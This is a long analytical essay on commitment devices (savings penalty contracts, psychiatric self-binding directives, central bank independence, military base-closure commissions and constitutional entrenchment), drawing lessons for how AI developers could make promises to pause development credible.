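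John thinks many clients chose a penalty too small to change what they did. Four-fifths had picked the minimum. Her model explains how someone could do this while sincerely wanting to save. Suppose a saver will have to give up 10 to get a benefit of 16 later. She expects that when the time comes, the benefit will feel half as large as it is. Saving would feel like a loss of 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2, so she signs a contract with a penalty of 2. But the benefit feels only 0.4 times as large, and saving feels like a loss of 3.6. That is more than the penalty, so she pays the penalty instead of saving and ends up worse off than if she had never signed.

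A saver could protect herself by choosing a much larger penalty, but she would also have to pay it if she lost her income. She therefore picks the smallest penalty she thinks will work. In John's model, anyone who signs such a contract after underestimating the temptation even slightly will break it.

A slightly larger penalty isn't necessarily better. With a penalty of 3, the saver would still default and would lose more, whereas a penalty of 4 would make her save. The hypothetical developer that loses 15 by pausing and 5 by breaking its promise is in the same position. If its embarrassment at a breach rose from 5 to 12, it still wouldn't pause, and people who had relied on the promise would be no safer. The prospect of the larger loss might, however, have deterred it from making the promise in the first place.

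The smoking trial shows a similar pattern. Smokers who failed the test had an average of 277 pesos at stake, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. This doesn't prove that larger deposits made people quit, since determined quitters may deposit more, and someone who has started smoking again has good reason to stop adding money.

In one of the other trials John reviews, data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their day's pay if they missed a target, and those who chose it met the target 97% of the time. The workers set their own targets, which were modest, but not the penalty, which was large. By contrast, only 20% of people who bet money on losing weight won their bets. Large penalties therefore seem to hold people to modest promises, though a comparison between such different trials is weak evidence. A near-perfect record can also be a sign of an easy target, as it would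 be for an AI developer that set its trigger for pausing very high.

### Do people know which contract they need?

Economists often take demand for commitment devices as a sign of self-knowledge. In the locked-account trial, women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. Ashraf and colleagues found no clear effect among men.

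*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by offering gym members contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often. Someone who signs up because she knows she exercises too little has no reason to take the second kind. Yet about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. The study found little connection between taking a contract and being time-inconsistent, or even believing oneself to be. Demand for the contracts fell when people were given information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency.

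John's results fit this last finding. Present-biased people who reported strong temptation were less likely to take the instalment account, perhaps because they could see it was too weak for them. Those who took it anyway chose larger penalties. (Only about 110 people took the account, so this is a suggestion more than a finding.)

The gym contracts increased exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them made people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same amount of exercise more efficiently. By contrast, *The controlled choice design and private paternalism in pawnshop borrowing* reports that commitment was very effective at lowering borrowers' costs and preventing default. A commitment device can therefore work well even if people are bad at judging whether they need it, which is an argument for having someone else choose it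 for them.

People may also sign commitment contracts because others are watching. Exley and Naecker (2017) found in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* that demand for such devices was higher when the choice was observable. AI developers make their promises very publicly, so the number of companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit is weak evidence of how many thought they needed to be bound.

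### When the signer is a company

The small sums in these trials matter less than they may seem to, because the savers' temptations were small too. But they make it harder to know how much effort a signer would put into escaping a commitment. A developer that stood to lose billions of dollars would hire lawyers, which no saver would do to recover 150 pesos.

The trials also had an enforcer. Before the savings plan began, the bank in John's trial took an opening deposit large enough to cover the minimum penalty. Clients could choose a larger penalty, but the bank could collect it only if they had enough in the account. A developer that promises to pause has usually deposited nothing with anyone. Even among the savers, 45 of the 159 people who signed up for the instalment account never paid the opening deposit, which was due a week later.

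A company might judge its future temptations better than an individual saver, since it employs people to forecast revenue and study competitors. But a company that mainly wanted to impress regulators might deliberately choose a weak penalty, which John's savers probably did by mistake.

Low take-up is also a bigger problem for AI developers than for smokers. A smoker who signs a contract and quits gets the full benefit even if the other 89% refuse to sign, but a pause may achieve little if rivals carry on.

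### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar disorder use a commitment device with far higher stakes. During a manic episode, a person may sleep very little, spend recklessly and refuse treatment because he feels wonderful. While he is well, he can write a self-binding directive, a Ulysses contract in the full sense, asking clinicians to treat him in a later episode even if he then objects, and in hospital if necessary. The evidence on these directives comes from laws and surveys because researchers can't easily assign compulsory treatment at random.

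The patient writes the trigger, usually with a clinician's help. It might be three nights with almost no sleep, or giving away large sums of money. Someone else has to decide whether the trigger has been met, because a manic patient would say he had never felt better.

The Dutch Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020, gives that decision to outsiders. The patient and his clinician write down the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin and end, what it may include, and how long it may last. If those circumstances seem to have occurred, an independent psychiatrist examines him and a judge decides whether to authorize the care. The procedure protects the patient from a clinician who is too quick to intervene, but it takes time, and treatment may be most useful in the first days of an episode.

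Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, analyzed written answers from 565 people in the UK who said they had a diagnosis of the disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, 12% rejected them, and the rest were ambivalent. Among those in favor, 89% said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, and endorsing directives did not commit them to signing one, so far fewer might sign. In the Philippines, more than half of the smokers offered a contract had expected to quit within six months, but only 11% signed.

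Many patients have been through several episodes and know whether they later regretted the judgements they made when ill or those they made when well. A board of directors has no such experience to help it decide whether to trust its cautious members or its impatient ones, and a psychiatrist can't certify that a company's judgement has become distorted. A developer could still borrow the Dutch arrangement, in which the patient writes the trigger and outsiders apply it.

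### Avoiding a catastrophe when nobody knows the threshold

A saver or a patient only has to overcome his own temptation, but developers also have to rely on one another. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem with groups of ten students. Each student could contribute to a common effort, and everyone lost a large sum if the total fell below a threshold. The groups could discuss targets and make non-binding pledges beforehand. When they knew the threshold, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the groups knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost certain.

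Suppose, for example, that ten people will each lose $15 unless together they buy 50 tokens at $1 each. If everyone else buys five, the last person gains by buying five too, because he spends $5 to save $15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tokens. Each $1 token then reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer and $1.50 to the group. The group would gain if everyone bought ten tokens, but each person saves money by buying none.

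If the range were only 45 to 55, each token would reduce the chance of the loss by ten percentage points once the total had reached 45. A token would then be worth $1.50 to its buyer, so people would again have a reason to buy their share. In this example, the incentive changes at a range of 15 tokens. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a second experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), and found a similar threshold. Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large. A modest improvement in knowledge may therefore achieve nothing if the range is still too wide.

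AI developers probably face the harder case, in which the threshold is uncertain. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model knew where the safety threshold was, but nobody can say at what level of capability a real AI system becomes catastrophic, and each developer can tell itself that one more training run will add only slightly to the risk. Agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible doesn't solve this problem, because the students had it even though they knew how much they stood to lose.

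A written trigger can be more precise than our knowledge of the danger. If a regulator imposed a large fine on any developer that continued past a certain test score, the developer would know exactly what the next step would cost, even if nobody knew whether it was dangerous. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers near it would surely say so. But an arbitrary threshold with a real penalty may still restrain them better than a vague promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous.

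### One common promise or several separate ones

Each AI developer has so far written its own safety framework. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested whether groups cooperate more when they negotiate a single commitment that applies equally to everyone. Their subjects negotiated contributions to a shared benefit, and some had more to gain or less to lose by cooperating than others. Groups that negotiated a uniform commitment cooperated more than groups whose members each made their own commitment, and more than groups that negotiated a joint agreement with terms tailored to each member.

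The advantage comes from what each person gets in return for promising more. Suppose four people can pay into a fund, and every dollar paid in returns 40 cents to each of them. Someone who raises only her own pledge by a dollar loses 60 cents. If all four raise their pledges by a dollar, each pays one dollar more and receives $1.60 more. When the lowest proposal becomes binding on all four, each person can safely propose a high level because she will never have to pay more than the others.

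The uniform commitment worked better whether the experimenters enforced agreements or the subjects had to sustain them on their own, but it gained the most from enforcement. This is a serious limitation for AI developers, who have no experimenter to enforce their agreements.

Developers would also have to agree on what the common level measures. Contributions in dollars are easy to compare, but the existing frameworks promise different kinds of sacrifice. If the lowest proposal bound everyone, a single developer that preferred to race could prevent any joint pause by proposing none. The others could agree among themselves without it, but they would then be pausing while it continued.

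## Evidence from central banks and other independent agencies

Governments, like AI developers, have nobody above them to enforce their promises. A government hands monetary policy to a central bank through a law that it can ignore or repeal, so McCallum thought such arrangements only relocate the temptation to inflate. Dozens of countries have tried delegation anyway, so economists can check whether inflation fell. Both governments and AI companies need to protect an official who must sometimes say no, although deciding whether to halt AI development is very different from setting interest rates.

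### Measuring independence

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story in which two friends put their cookies in a box, tie it with string and set it on a high shelf. One points out that they can still climb the ladder to reach it. Governments can likewise get around a central bank law, so the study measured both what the law said and what governments did.

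"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries, decade by decade from 1950 to 1989. It rates each bank's charter from 0 to 1 on 16 points. A governor whose term lasts more than eight years scores 1 for tenure, while one who serves at the appointer's discretion scores 0. A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and one that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0. An officer whom an AI company's chief executive can hire and fire at will would score 0 on both points. The other points cover who wins a dispute over policy, how prominent price stability is among the bank's stated goals, and how freely the government can borrow from the bank. The borrowing rules carry half the total weight.

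To measure central banks' independence in practice, researchers counted how often the governor changed. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition he offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year. Low turnover can be misleading, however, because a governor who does as he is told may keep his job for decades.

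Some of the study's figures for the 1980s show that law and practice can differ widely. Inflation is in log points, which are close to ordinary percentages at low rates but well below them at high ones. Argentina's 143 means prices roughly quadrupled in an average year.

| Country | Legal independence (0 to 1) | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
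| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 41 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

The American and Turkish central bank laws scored almost the same on independence, but Turkey changed its governor four times as often and had far more inflation. Japan's law gave its bank very little independence, yet Japanese inflation was as low as West Germany's. Cukierman and colleagues point to Japan's Ministry of Finance, which strongly influenced the bank and was unusually averse to inflation. Delegating decisions to a cautious agent adds little if the people who appoint him are already cautious.

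### What the scores predict

The most famous result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little visible difference to growth or unemployment. This was a pleasant surprise, because Rogoff's theory implies that a banker who dislikes inflation will do less to soften recessions.

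The relationship is weaker in other data. The correlation between legal independence and inflation is about −0.24 when calculated from Cukierman and colleagues' figures for 21 industrial countries in the 1980s, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Iceland had inflation of 32, and its law gave the central bank a middling degree of independence. Excluding Iceland, the correlation is about −0.50.

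Over all four decades, they found that legal independence did predict lower inflation in industrial countries. By their estimate, a country with 7% inflation that raised its score from Britain's 0.27 to West Germany's 0.69 could expect about 4% instead. But the limits on lending to the government accounted for this result. The rules about the governor, the procedure for settling disputes and the bank's stated goals added nothing that the study could detect. A lending limit removes an option, and anyone with the bank's accounts can check it, whereas a stated goal leaves a great deal to whoever interprets it. (The explanation isn't complete, because legal independence did not predict how fast the banks' lending to governments grew.)

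In developing countries, the central bank's legal independence did not predict inflation, but turnover of its governors strongly did. By the study's estimate, a country with 10% inflation that went from replacing its governor every five years to replacing him every year would have inflation of around 46%. Some of this reflects governors who lost their jobs because inflation was high. Cukierman and colleagues tested for that and found what they call a vicious circle, in which frequent turnover in one decade was followed by higher inflation in the next, and high inflation was also followed by more turnover.

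### Does independence cause low inflation?

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, one of the main objections to the early studies is that a country's desire for stability may lead it to make its central bank independent.

The economist Adam Posen made the objection more specific in two papers, published in 1993 and 1995. He argued that a central bank has no army and few voters, so it can resist a government only if somebody powerful takes its side. He thought the financial sector usually did this, because banks that have lent at fixed rates lose when prices rise. He used four features of a country, such as whether it had a federal constitution and whether its central bank also supervised commercial banks, to build an index of how effectively the sector could oppose inflation. The index predicted both central bank independence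 and low inflation, and after he controlled for it, legal independence explained little more about inflation. A federal constitution is a very indirect sign of what bankers want, so the index may have picked up something else. But his account fits events in West Germany in 1956, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly attacked an interest rate rise and much of the press sided with the central bank.

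Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared a wider set of countries in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997). They found that central bank independence mattered little for inflation once they allowed for a country's openness to trade, political stability, public debt and past inflation. Inflation reduces what debts are worth, so a government with large debts gains more from it and may gain enough to override any statute. Debt also made a pause promise harder to keep in the earlier example of a developer that had borrowed to build a data center.

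Comparing a country before and after a reform removes some of these difficulties. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors did this in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), and found that the effect of reform depended on how far a country's political institutions already constrained its rulers. Reform did the most where constraints were intermediate, in countries with bad policies but enough respect for law that a statute could make a difference. It changed little where constraints were strong, because policy was mostly sound already, or where they were very weak, because rulers ignored the law. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and had one of the worst hyperinflations in history by 2008.

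"When Does Policy Reform Work? The Case of Central Bank Independence" also reports signs of a "seesaw" in some countries, where governments that could no longer print money to please their supporters raised public spending instead. An AI developer under a narrow promise could do something similar, for instance by delaying a public release while using the model in its own research.

The former socialist countries provide another test, because most of them wrote new central bank laws in the 1990s. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti (2001), in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, scored the laws of 26 of these countries and found that many were stricter than rich countries' laws had been in the 1980s. In the first years after communism, the strict laws had no visible effect on inflation, but they were associated with lower inflation in countries that had sustained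 market reforms for some time. A new law may therefore have little effect until courts, lenders and voters are used to relying on it.

A more recent study of 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez's *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), did find that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. The effect was stronger in more democratic countries but also appeared in undemocratic ones. Its data cover many reforms that came too late for the 1992 study. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* later traced central bank laws in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and found a general movement toward independence. That trend makes the effect of independence on inflation harder to isolate, because inflation was falling in much of the world at the same time, including in countries that reformed little.

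### The Bank of England in May 1997

Britain's 1997 central bank reform was sudden enough that bond prices showed how investors reacted to it. The Labour Party won the election on 1 May. Five days later the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would now set interest rates instead of his own office. Labour had not promised this in the campaign, and few investors expected it so soon.

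Britain sells ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. If the ordinary bond yields 7% a year and the inflation-linked one yields 3.5% plus inflation, investors do equally well from both when inflation is about 3.5%. The difference between the two yields is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. It also includes a premium for uncertainty about inflation, so it can fall when investors become more certain, even if their average forecast hasn't changed.

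The expected inflation implied by long-term bonds fell by roughly half a percentage point within weeks of Brown's announcement. Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco analyzed the bonds in 1998 and concluded that the announcement had lowered expected inflation. Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the day of the announcement, which may explain part of the fall. But such a small rise should have little effect on inflation ten or twenty years ahead, and long-term inflation expectations fell too.

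Investors reacted a year before Parliament's new law took effect, so they were responding to a promise. They had reasons to believe it, because a minister would have had to reverse the decision publicly, and the bond market would have raised the government's borrowing costs within hours. There is no such market for pause promises, and a company that quietly weakened one might face no consequences for years, if ever.

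The government kept the right to set the goal, as Debelle and Fischer had recommended. It told the Bank to aim for inflation of 2.5%, and if inflation missed the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor had to write the finance minister an open letter explaining why. Anybody could compare the monthly inflation figure with the target. The law also has an escape clause that lets the finance ministry give the Bank orders on interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances". The ministry has to put any such order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. Ministers did not use this power in the financial crisis of 2008 or in the pandemic.

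### Turkey's governors

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, after a banking crisis, and inflation fell from above 50% to single digits within a few years. A 2018 decree gave the president control over appointing the governor. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, saying the governor had not followed instructions to cut interest rates. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, cut them and lost his job in November 2020 after the currency fell sharply. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised rates to 19%. Erdoğan removed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

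When trading opened after Ağbal's dismissal, the lira fell by as much as 15%. This did not deter Erdoğan, and under the new governor the bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Turkey changed governors five times in the six years from 2019 to 2024, or 0.83 times a year, close to Argentina's average between 1950 and 1989.

Erdoğan had long maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe. In the terms used earlier for a halt decision, he and his governors disagreed about the danger itself as well as how much weight to give it. An agent chosen to resist temptation will also face people who sincerely believe the agent is wrong. Markets reacted sharply and quickly, but the harm fell mostly on Turkish households, and no court or legislature stopped the president.

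### The American removal cases

The US Federal Reserve has better protection than its middling score in the 1980s suggests. Its board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so a president can expect to fill only two seats in a four-year term unless a governor leaves early. The president may remove a governor only "for cause," and no president had tried to before August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook. He cited an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies this and says Trump wants her out because she would not lower interest rates.

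A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged her removal. The Supreme Court left that order in place in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided five to four on 29 June. The majority held that a governor must hear the evidence and have a chance to answer it before the president can remove her. It did not decide whether the mortgage allegation was sufficient cause, though it said the threshold is substantial. The Court reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would think about that when they voted. The central banker in Lohmann's model likewise gives way to a threat that nobody carries out.

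On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled the other way for almost all other independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection violates the Constitution, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported such protections. The dissenting justices warned that presidents could now remove the heads of many other agencies without cause, including those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

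The majority treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because it continues a tradition of independent banks dating to the country's founding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, found the two rulings hard to reconcile, asking, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" (quoted in Talking Points Memo). A new AI agency could hardly claim a comparable history of independence. A federal regulator with the power to halt training runs would be enforcing the law against private companies, and the president could very probably fire its heads at will.

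Cook's position remains uncertain. The Court said in a footnote that the president could try again to fire her if he gave proper notice, and in August the White House gave her three weeks to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). It then set up a committee of three administration figures, including Trump's chief economic adviser, to hear the case. Her lawyer calls the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is due on 14 December 2026, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), a report on a German investors' website.

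In the meantime she has kept voting. According to the same report, on 28 October she was one of two dissenters who wanted to raise interest rates at once, while the president was pressing for lower ones. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed trade commissioners, also won in the district court, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and she was out of office while her case continued. Whether each woman stayed in office during her lawsuit mattered as much in practice as the final ruling. It would matter even more for an officer at an AI company, because fifteen months is far longer than the commercial life of many AI models.

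The history in the *Cook* opinion also supports Posen. The Second Bank of the United States was highly independent, since 20 of its 25 directors answered only to private shareholders. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, campaigned against it and easily won re-election. The country then had no central bank for about 80 years, until a panic in 1907 caused some 130 banks to fail and created a constituency for a new one.

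### Why governments delegate regulation

Governments also delegate decisions about electricity, telephones and medicines. Once an electricity company has built a power station, a government is tempted to win votes by forcing the company's prices down, much as it is tempted to tax savings that people have already made. In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi asked whether governments create independent regulators to solve this problem. He adapted the central bank index to score Western European regulators on criteria such as how their heads are appointed and dismissed and who controls their budgets.

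His results support this explanation. Regulators had more independence in industries where governments most needed investors' trust. Governments also delegated less when many parties or institutions had to agree before policy could change. Those obstacles already made promises believable, so governments needed an independent agency less. An AI company whose chief executive can change the safety framework alone therefore needs an outside decision-maker more than a company that must first persuade several bodies with different interests. The study explains only why governments grant formal independence, and doesn't measure whether the regulators then resisted political pressure.

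### Closing military bases

The United States used a different arrangement to close military bases. Most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many, but each fought to keep those in their own district. After Congress added new requirements for closures in 1977, the military closed no major base for about a decade.

A 1988 law let a temporary commission choose which military bases to close. Under the version Congress adopted in 1990, the defense department proposes a list of closures and the commission revises it. The president must accept or reject the whole list, though he may send it back once for changes. If he accepts it, Congress cannot amend it, and the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Since the president could veto that resolution, opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both houses.

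A simplified example shows why it matters that Congress can't amend the list. Suppose ten of 100 districts each have a surplus base. Closing a base costs its district 20 and saves the country 50, or 0.5 for each district. If all ten close, the 90 other districts gain 5 each, so the list passes easily. But if members could remove bases one at a time, saving a colleague's base would cost each of their districts only 0.5, and the colleague could return the favor later. All ten bases might survive, although 90 districts would be worse off.

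The commissions of 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995 closed 97 major bases (16, 26, 28 and 27 respectively), and another in 2005 closed more than 20. Congress never blocked a commission's list of closures. In 2005 the House of Representatives voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to reject that year's list.

The end of the Cold War would have led to some closures anyway, but Congress passed the first law a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Events since 2005 also suggest that the procedure mattered. The defense department told Congress in 2017 that about a fifth of its base capacity was surplus, and Congress still refused to authorize another commission. Some members had lost trust in the process after 1995, when President Clinton tried to keep jobs at two listed bases in California and Texas by giving the work to private contractors. Each commission also expires after its work, so Congress has to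 bind itself again each time. It was willing to do this when members did not yet know whose bases would be listed.

AI developers could use the same opportunity before they know which company's model will meet a trigger first. An outside panel could also propose safeguards, testing and a delay as one package, so that a board could not accept the easier parts and reject the delay.

### Which features the evidence supports

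Protection from dismissal has the strongest support, provided it exists in practice. Turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation where the statutes did not, and Turkey's central bank lost control of inflation after its governors lost their job security. For an AI company, the best evidence would be an officer who had stopped something valuable and was still in the job a year later. A long tenure without disputes would prove little, because an officer who never opposes the company can also keep the job, as a compliant governor can.

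The evidence for a measurable goal is weaker. The wording of a bank's objectives did not predict inflation in the 1992 study, but few of the banks it covered had a numerical target. Britain's target came with independence, so nobody can separate their effects. An AI company can't wait for catastrophes to happen before deciding whether to halt, so a goal that outsiders could check would have to be something like a test result or a deadline for finishing a safeguard.

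The kind of constituency Posen describes is the hardest of these to measure and may be the most important. Savers and lenders lose money to inflation every year, and some of them are rich and organized. The people who would benefit from an AI pause are scattered, and most would never know they had benefited. Customers and investors are better organized and often want the model released. A developer could ask insurers to cover losses caused by its models, which would give at least one powerful group a financial reason to object if the company removed the person who could order a pause.

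## Evidence from constitutions and fiscal rules

A law that protects a central banker lasts only until the legislature repeals it. Governments have tried to make some promises safer by entrenching them, or making them harder to change than ordinary decisions, for instance by requiring a supermajority or a waiting period. Constitutions are the main example. Fiscal rules, which limit how much a government may borrow, are the closest parallel to the numerical triggers in AI safety frameworks. Several governments have reached their limit and had to decide whether to obey it.

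### The English crown's debts

English kings were unreliable borrowers for much of the seventeenth century. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan, and demanded that the lenders renew it. They did not get their money back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on debts of more than a million pounds.

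North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why concern for reputation didn't prevent this. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but a king who might lose his throne in a war cares little about how easily he can borrow in ten years. In Barro and Gordon's terms, he values the next period less just when he is most tempted to cheat.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II and gained much more control over the crown's finances. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national income. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6%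 and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude from this increased lending at lower rates that lenders had come to trust the government.

No higher authority could enforce the settlement between the king and Parliament, so each needed a reason to keep it. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, so its threat to remove another was believable. It also gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, which left him with less need to break the settlement. A promise to pause would likewise be cheaper for an AI developer to keep if it had the right to suspend payments to its suppliers.

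### The constitution or the party in power?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, doubt that lenders trusted the new arrangements so quickly. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and that they moved with Dutch rates. Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

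Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A lender who distrusts a borrower may refuse to lend, since a high rate gives the borrower another reason to default. English kings before 1688 got no voluntary long-term loans at all, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the later ones. The amount people were willing to lend is better evidence, and it rose abruptly. William wanted to borrow more than James had because he was at war, but lenders could have refused.

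Cox also has a different explanation of what held the crown to its promises. Parliament had granted James most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for only six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. To measure this threat, Cox discounts the revenue that Parliament could cut off and divides it by the crown's total income. William and Mary received about £2.90 million a year, of which about £0.69 million was permanent. If the other £2.21 million could lapse in a year, then at a discount rate of 10% the threat was worth

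(2.21 / 1.1) / 2.90 = 69% of their income.

For James the figure was 7%. William's money stopped unless Parliament voted for it again, so Parliament did not have to catch him in a breach and then organize a punishment. An AI developer whose permission to train frontier models lapsed every six months would be in a similar position to William.

In *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, Stasavage (2002) points out that most members of Parliament were landowners, who might have welcomed a default because it would have let them cut the land tax. Financiers made up only 10% to 15% of the House of Commons. Stasavage argues that their loans were safe when the Whig party was strong. Most Whigs were landowners too, but they sided with the financiers on debt in return for their support on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. The rival Tories opposed both a large debt and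 the land tax that paid for it.

The events of 1710 fit this account. Queen Anne appointed a Tory ministry, and the Tories then won a landslide in the Commons. The constitution had not changed, but Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for new loans. The next year it made holders of its short-term navy debts exchange them for shares in a new trading company. Stasavage estimates that interest rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did, though his estimate is based on few loans. In *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), he argues that the revolution in British public finance was consolidated only in 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began.

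According to Stasavage, one proposal in 1715 to limit the French monarchy was meant to help the government repudiate its debts, and few of the government's creditors would have sat in a representative assembly. Requiring more people to approve a change protects a promise only if those who would lose if it were broken have enough votes to block the change.

### How long constitutions last

Only half of constitutions survive for more than nineteen years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), counted 792 new constitutional systems since 1789, of which 192 were still in force.

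In their theory, the main threat to a constitution is a president or other executive who wants more power than it allows, often during a war or an economic crisis. The executive can respect the limit, amend the constitution, obtain a convenient interpretation of it, or suspend or replace it. An AI developer that reaches the trigger for a pause it doesn't want has much the same choices. It can pause, rewrite its safety framework, decide that the test result doesn't count, or carry on regardless.

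Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easy to amend, specific, and inclusive, meaning that many groups take part in making and maintaining them. They compare the US Constitution, which has lasted despite being weak on all three, to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and lived to 122.

Norway's constitution of 1814 is more typical of the survivors. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, who attribute the constitution's long life mainly to how easy it is to change. An amendment still needs a two-thirds majority, and a member must propose it in one parliament, after which only the parliament chosen at the next election can vote on it. Like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested, this lets politicians correct a bad rule but keeps them from dropping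 a rule as soon as it constrains them.

These findings are about how long constitutions last, not whether governments obey them. A constitution may last because a ruler ignores it and never bothers to replace it. Parties that already get on well may also find it easier to write an inclusive constitution, which may then last more because of their good relations than because of its text.

### Why the powerful obey, and whom the rules bind

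*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) asks what makes leaders obey a constitution when they command the police and the army, and why a popular president would accept limits that most of the country wanted him to ignore. People often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, but a document cannot physically restrain anyone. To illustrate the puzzle, a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend one another's work, points out that presidents of the United States do not jail all their opponents and that Congress does not abolish the Supreme Court.

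James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, put little faith in written declarations of rights, which he called "parchment barriers." He relied instead on rival institutions to check one another. Levinson replies that a written document also creates those institutions, so we still need to explain why powerful people respect them.

One explanation, which Weingast gave later, is that a written rule helps people act together. A citizen who resists a ruler alone will probably go to prison, but a ruler can't imprison everyone. Each person therefore wants to resist only if others will, and with a clear rule they all know which act should prompt them to resist. By the same reasoning, a precise trigger for a pause could help an AI developer's employees, customers and regulators recognize the same breach at the same time. If the company had promised only to "pause if the risks become unacceptable,"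 they would first have to agree on whether it had broken its word.

In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz replies that Levinson overlooks political morality, because some officials obey out of a sense of obligation. He is surely right about some people, but a promise that relies on that sense of obligation may fail when someone who lacks it takes office.

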